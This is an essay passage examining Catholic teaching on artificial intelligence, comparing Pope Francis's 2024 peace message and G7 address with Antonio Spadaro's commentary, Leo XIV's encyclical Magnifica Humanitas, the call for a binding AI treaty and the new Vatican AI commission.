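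A machine's performance does not settle whether it understands. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man following a rulebook for Chinese characters could give perfect written answers without understanding a word. His critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man and rulebook. Better AI makes their reply more attractive but does not prove it. Roberto Di Ceglie sides with Spadaro in *L'IA funziona l'uomo invece vive* (2026), an article in the Milan newspaper il Giornale, and denies that machines grasp truth or are conscious, but the article's introduction says that people remain at the centre "per ora", for now. Spadaro makes no such reservation, yet in his November notes he quotes Leo as saying that everyone, including the designers, knows little about how these systems work. With so little knowledge, nobody can be certain that the systems lack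 understanding, though fluent text is poor evidence that they have it.

Spadaro makes a better argument about love in his Pavia lecture than in his essay. He quotes Leo's view that compassion finds its place in human limits, and adds that a humanity without fragility would also lack compassion. A nurse who sits with a dying man will die one day too, whereas a program has no fear or loss of its own to draw on. This is close to Francis's advice that wisdom matures by "embracing our vulnerabilities". The argument assumes that compassion requires a shared weakness, but someone who judges compassion by its effects on the patient need not accept this.

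Progress in AI does not change the claim about moral responsibility. In the October 2025 essay, Spadaro describes a robot that delivers Buddhist sermons in Kyoto, a chatbot that led a Lutheran service in Germany, and a "digital Jesus" in Lucerne that speaks a hundred languages. He asks whether a machine can "console, forgive, or accompany". Forgiveness is the clearest case, because someone who forgives gives up a claim against the person who did the wrong. A chatbot has no such claim, even if it can produce a flawless sentence of forgiveness.

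## AI as power, and the call for a binding treaty

In the peace message and at the G7, Francis gave different reasons for denying that technology is neutral. In his essay on the two popes, Spadaro condenses both into the idea that AI is a form of power, and from there makes the case for regulating it.

### Why technology is not neutral

Francis begins the peace message with the people who make technology. He writes that the direction of research reflects "personal, social and cultural values", and that its results have an ethical side because somebody decided what to design and for what purpose. He calls AI devices "socio-technical systems" because their effects depend on their design, their owners' aims and the setting in which they are used. Two companies could build language-learning apps on the same model, but if one wants its pupils to become fluent and the other wants them to keep paying,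 the lessons will differ.

In the Holy See Press Office text of his G7 speech, Francis tells the leaders that technology always represents "a form of order in social relations and an arrangement of power", which enables some people to do certain things and prevents others from doing different ones. For instance, a food delivery company can use its app to change what it pays per trip from hour to hour, while the courier cannot see the rule or argue with whoever wrote it. Francis adds that this power always includes the inventors' view of the world. The app might record how fast the courier arrives but not how many red lights she ran, because its designers cared about speed.

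Francis also warns about prejudice in the data, which is a separate problem. Engineers can partly correct it, but that doesn't change who holds power. If they made face recognition equally accurate for every ethnic group, the police could still use it to identify everyone at a demonstration, and more accurately than before.

In the G7 address, Francis says that the benefits or harm of AI "will depend on its use". This sounds like the familiar view that tools are neutral, but he then qualifies the remark by contrasting AI with a knife. Use still matters, though designers have already made some uses easy and others nearly impossible. Spadaro puts less weight on use. In his November 2026 lecture notes, he credits Leo with rejecting the neutral-tool view from the start, and adds that people can put down a hammer but cannot step outside an environment.

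### The technocratic paradigm

Francis worries most about what he calls the "technocratic paradigm", a way of thinking that treats every question as one of efficiency and control. He developed the idea in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. In the peace message, he describes a system that allies the economy with technology and tends to ignore "anything unrelated to its immediate interests". Hospital managers who thought this way would count the patients they discharged each day and stop asking whether those patients had anyone waiting for them at home.

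Francis connects this with the loss of a "sense of limit". He writes that people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves and may end up under a "technological dictatorship". He also warns that knowledge and wealth could accumulate in the hands of a few and endanger democratic societies.

AI suits this way of thinking because it works on data. Francis told the G7 that it might limit people's view of the world to "realities expressible in numbers" and to fixed categories, so that whatever a program cannot record is left out of the decision. He then asked the leaders to make AI "a bulwark" against the paradigm, but did not explain how a tool that encourages this way of thinking could also restrain it. Software that helps a tenant contest an eviction, or a refugee understand a form, would give some power to people who have little. But selling to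 them would bring in little money, so someone would have to fund the software for reasons other than profit. Francis left this to governments, saying that "the onus is on politics" to make good use of AI possible.

### What the treaty would cover

In the last section of the peace message, Francis asks for a "binding international treaty that regulates the development and use of artificial intelligence". States would go on regulating AI at home, while international organisations would help them reach agreements and coordinate enforcement. He wants the rules to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones.

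He doesn't list the treaty's contents, but the problems he discusses earlier in the message, from automated mortgage decisions to weapons, indicate what he wants it to cover. Where AI manipulates people's choices, he wants its producers, the organisations that deploy it and the public authorities to bear "clear legal responsibility". He thinks it isn't enough to presume that designers will behave ethically, and he asks for bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people AI affects.

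Francis leaves most of the treaty's terms to negotiators. He notes that science has no single definition of AI, but he doesn't offer one for the treaty. He also doesn't discuss inspections, penalties or what to do about states that refuse to join. He repeated the call for a treaty in the communications message, but not in the G7 address, although the leaders he was addressing could have started negotiations. In that address, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons and praised the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles from 2020.

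The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that included the Holy See. The convention excludes national defence, so a government could join it without accepting any limit on weapons. Each country also chooses how to deal with private companies, and need not promise to hold them to the same obligations as public authorities.

### Spadaro's route from power to purposes

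In the essay that Pearls and Irritations republished, Spadaro writes that AI is a powerful instrument and that "like all power, it carries the risk of manipulation, inequality, and violence". Later he says that algorithms decide who sees what, who gets a loan and who gets a job interview, so ethics "can no longer be a luxury". He then introduces the call for a binding treaty.

This is a fair summary of Francis, but a company could accept that AI is power and promise to use it well, and Spadaro doesn't explain why that promise wouldn't be enough. Francis does, when he refuses to rely on designers' good intentions and warns that profit and the thirst for power tempt people.

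Spadaro also describes the treaty as one to regulate the "use" of AI, dropping Francis's word "development". In his next lines, about Leo XIV, he writes that regulating AI is not enough and that "its purposes must also be regulated". This seems to go further than Francis only because Spadaro left out "development". A treaty on development would already apply when companies decide what a system is for, and Francis wanted ethical considerations to apply from the very beginning of research.

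Still, it is useful to distinguish rules about use from rules about purpose. A rule about use might require a scoring system to be accurate and open to appeal, while a rule about purpose would forbid certain kinds of scoring even if they were accurate. The European Union's AI Act contains such a ban on social scoring. Purposes are harder to regulate in general-purpose models, because the same model can write a school lesson or a fraudulent email, and its developer may not have intended either. Lawmakers can forbid people to use these models for particular purposes and require developers to guard against such uses, but they cannot approve one purpose in advance.

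Spadaro adds that Francis wanted public debates to include "the poor, migrants, children" and people who lack access to technology but bear its consequences. Francis wrote "the poor, the powerless and others who often go unheard". Migrants and children are Spadaro's examples, and they are reasonable because Francis mentions automated asylum decisions in the same message and he writes about young people growing up with technology. But children cannot take part in treaty negotiations, so someone would have to speak for them, and neither Francis nor Spadaro suggests who.

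### Fontana's objection and the question of foundations

Stefano Fontana's June 2024 editorial, published in English as *The Pope at the G7, an opportunity missed* (Daily Compass, 2024), criticizes Francis and is unrelated to Spadaro. Fontana complains that Francis's G7 speech is full of technical detail that papal teaching does not need, and that its ethics rest only on agreement. He argues that, for the Church, human dignity depends on God and on natural law, the moral order that Catholics believe reason can discover in human nature. Without that foundation, a consensus may be only a convergence of opinions or interests. He prefers Benedict XVI's 2009 encyclical *Caritas in veritate*, which describes a moral law that God has inscribed in the human heart.

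In the prepared text, Francis begins with God giving his Spirit to human beings, calls AI a use of "God-given creative potential" and speaks of people's openness to God, so Fontana is wrong that he "never mentions God". Francis names neither Jesus nor natural law, but his reference to *Gaudium et Spes* brings in the law in the human heart, which is close to what Benedict describes.

The complaint about technicalities is partly right. Technical claims go out of date, and Francis's claim that generative AI develops no new concepts is wrong about the systems of 2026. But his warning about software in the courts depends on some technical details.

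Francis has only a partial answer on foundations. He told the G7 that in a pluralistic world a single hierarchy of values may be hard to find, but that people can still find shared principles for resolving conflicts. Something similar happened with human rights in the 1940s, when, as the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled, people of opposed beliefs agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. Such an agreement can produce law, but if a government later denies that some group has the same dignity as everyone else, the signatories need a reason they never agreed on.

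Spadaro favours shared language, though he is writing about Leo and doesn't mention Fontana. In the essay on the two popes, he praises Leo's call for AI governance that draws on Catholic social teaching but is "translatable into secular, shareable terms". His lecture notes give the good example of subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do properly. Pius XI formulated it in a 1931 encyclical. It entered European law with the Maastricht Treaty and the Italian constitution in 2001, so a minister can now rely on it in court without knowing its papal origin.

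But Spadaro insists in the interview with Gressani that the response to AI must be theological as well as ethical, even though he describes dignity, the common good and subsidiarity as principles that belong to no single religion. He is closer to Fontana on the need for a foundation than his praise of secular terms suggests. *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Holy See published seven months after the G7 address, supplies a foundation in its first paragraph by treating intelligence as an essential part of how God made humans in his image.

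### A standard of concreteness

In his May 2026 essay, written before Leo's encyclical came out, Spadaro expected *Antiqua et Nova* to be its main source. He wrote that if early reports were right and Leo was raising the note's arguments to the level of full papal teaching, people would look back on it as the encyclical's "intellectual foundation".

He also argued that the new text should be judged by whether it moves from general principles to concrete realities, because Catholic social teaching has always been strongest when it did so. In his view, *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial labour, "worked" because Leo was willing to discuss wages and working hours. *Antiqua et Nova* worked because it named lethal autonomous weapons and algorithmic surveillance instead of referring only to "technological challenges".

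"Worked" is a strong word here, since Spadaro offers no evidence that the 2025 note changed what any army or police force does, and the note had been public for only sixteen months. When the Church names a weapon, governments learn what it wants them to prohibit. They need to know that before they can agree or refuse, but they may still refuse.

The standard is a good test of clarity, and Francis had met it before *Antiqua et Nova* appeared. Both of Spadaro's examples are in the peace message, where Francis discusses lethal autonomous weapons and the "pervasive use of surveillance". At the G7 he went further and asked for a ban on such weapons. His example of software that advises judges is as specific as anything *Rerum Novarum* said about wages in 1891. He is much vaguer in the closing pages on politics, where he asks for "healthy politics" without proposing a law, an institution or a date.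 The communications message is clear about deepfakes and cloned voices, but Francis mostly asks questions about the platforms instead of stating what he wants from them. The treaty is a concrete demand, but he says very little about what it should contain.

Spadaro could therefore have used the 2024 texts to support his argument. He starts his account with *Antiqua et Nova* instead, and so credits the note with a concreteness that came partly from those texts.

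### What the encyclical contained

After the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* was published, Spadaro judged that Leo had passed the test. In his article of 28 May 2026, he wrote that it shows the same willingness as *Rerum Novarum* to deal with concrete matters. He had earlier listed six passages that do so for Gressani. Leo asks for verifiable measures to protect and retrain workers whenever employers introduce automation, and for legal age limits on children's access to digital devices. He proposes that people learn to "fast" from AI, warns that returns on capital may replace income from work, and requires effective human control over lethal decisions. He also condemns the hidden labour behind AI, including that of data labellers and of children who mine rare earths.

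A parliament could use that list to draft a law on age limits, and a trade union could check whether an employer had retrained anyone. The advice to fast from AI, however, is for individuals. Francis had asked for a treaty, but none of the six passages includes a call for one.

Catholic teaching holds that God meant the earth's goods for everyone, and Leo extends this to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. Spadaro calls the idea powerful but thinks Leo doesn't adequately explain what it means in practice for a proprietary algorithm, or for a dataset built with billions in private investment. Leo mentions forms of sharing and access but doesn't specify them, so a company could not tell whether it must publish its model, license it cheaply or pay a tax.

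His prediction about the foundation was only partly right. Leo cites *Antiqua et Nova* several times, but he also acknowledges Francis's two messages. When Spadaro explained to Gressani how the encyclical differs from the 2025 note, he singled out its criticism of private transnational companies that concentrate power. That theme goes back to 2024, when Francis wrote of an "arrangement of power" in the G7 address and warned in the peace message about wealth and knowledge in few hands.

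Spadaro's account of what is new in the encyclical has a similar problem. The first new point he names in the article of 28 May is that AI is not morally neutral, but months earlier he had written that Francis "repeatedly insisted" on exactly this. Francis had cited *Laudato Si'* for it in the peace message. Leo's wording is more useful, because an auditor could turn it into four questions about a hiring program. Spadaro quotes him in the lecture notes as saying that every technical artefact carries choices about what it measures, what it ignores, what it optimises and how it classifies people.

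### The Vatican commission and Leo's October statement

Leo set up a commission on AI the day after he signed the encyclical. It brings together seven Vatican institutions, including Spadaro's own dicastery, and a different one coordinates it each year. Spadaro liked the design, which he compared to a network, but wondered whether its members would examine algorithms and data in detail and listen to outsiders. He feared the commission might become another Vatican body "destined to produce documents about other documents", and he kept the warning in his article after the encyclical came out.

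Spadaro's doubt carries some weight because he is a senior official of one of the commission's member institutions. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which coordinates the commission in its first year, reported the commission's first meeting on 26 June 2026. Spadaro told Gressani that the commission also governs how the Vatican uses AI. It could therefore prove his fear wrong by setting binding rules for Vatican offices and publishing what they buy and why.

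Spadaro was encouraged that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the speakers presenting the encyclical. Olah studies how AI models work internally, and Spadaro saw his invitation as a sign that the Vatican wanted to understand the technology. Spadaro also acknowledged a tension in the Vatican criticising the concentration of technological power while seeking dialogue with those who hold it. Francis's argument about makers applies here too. A company's researchers know things the commission needs to learn, but they also have an interest in which rules it recommends.

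The demand for rules has continued outside the Vatican. Santucci's *L'IA arriva al G7* (2026) reports that before the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026, two years after Francis's speech, bishops' conferences appealed to the G7 leaders to govern AI properly. On 30 October, Leo told participants in a conference on the future of AI that AI must not decide whether a person lives or dies, according to Zazoom's *Il Papa* (2026), an Italian news summary. Zazoom's *Papa Leone* (2026) adds that he wanted states to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

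Catholic World News (2026), in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, reported a broader version from Pope Leo, in which decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Including freedom extends the requirement to the prisoners in Francis's G7 address as well as the victims of war. Leo also told the scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.
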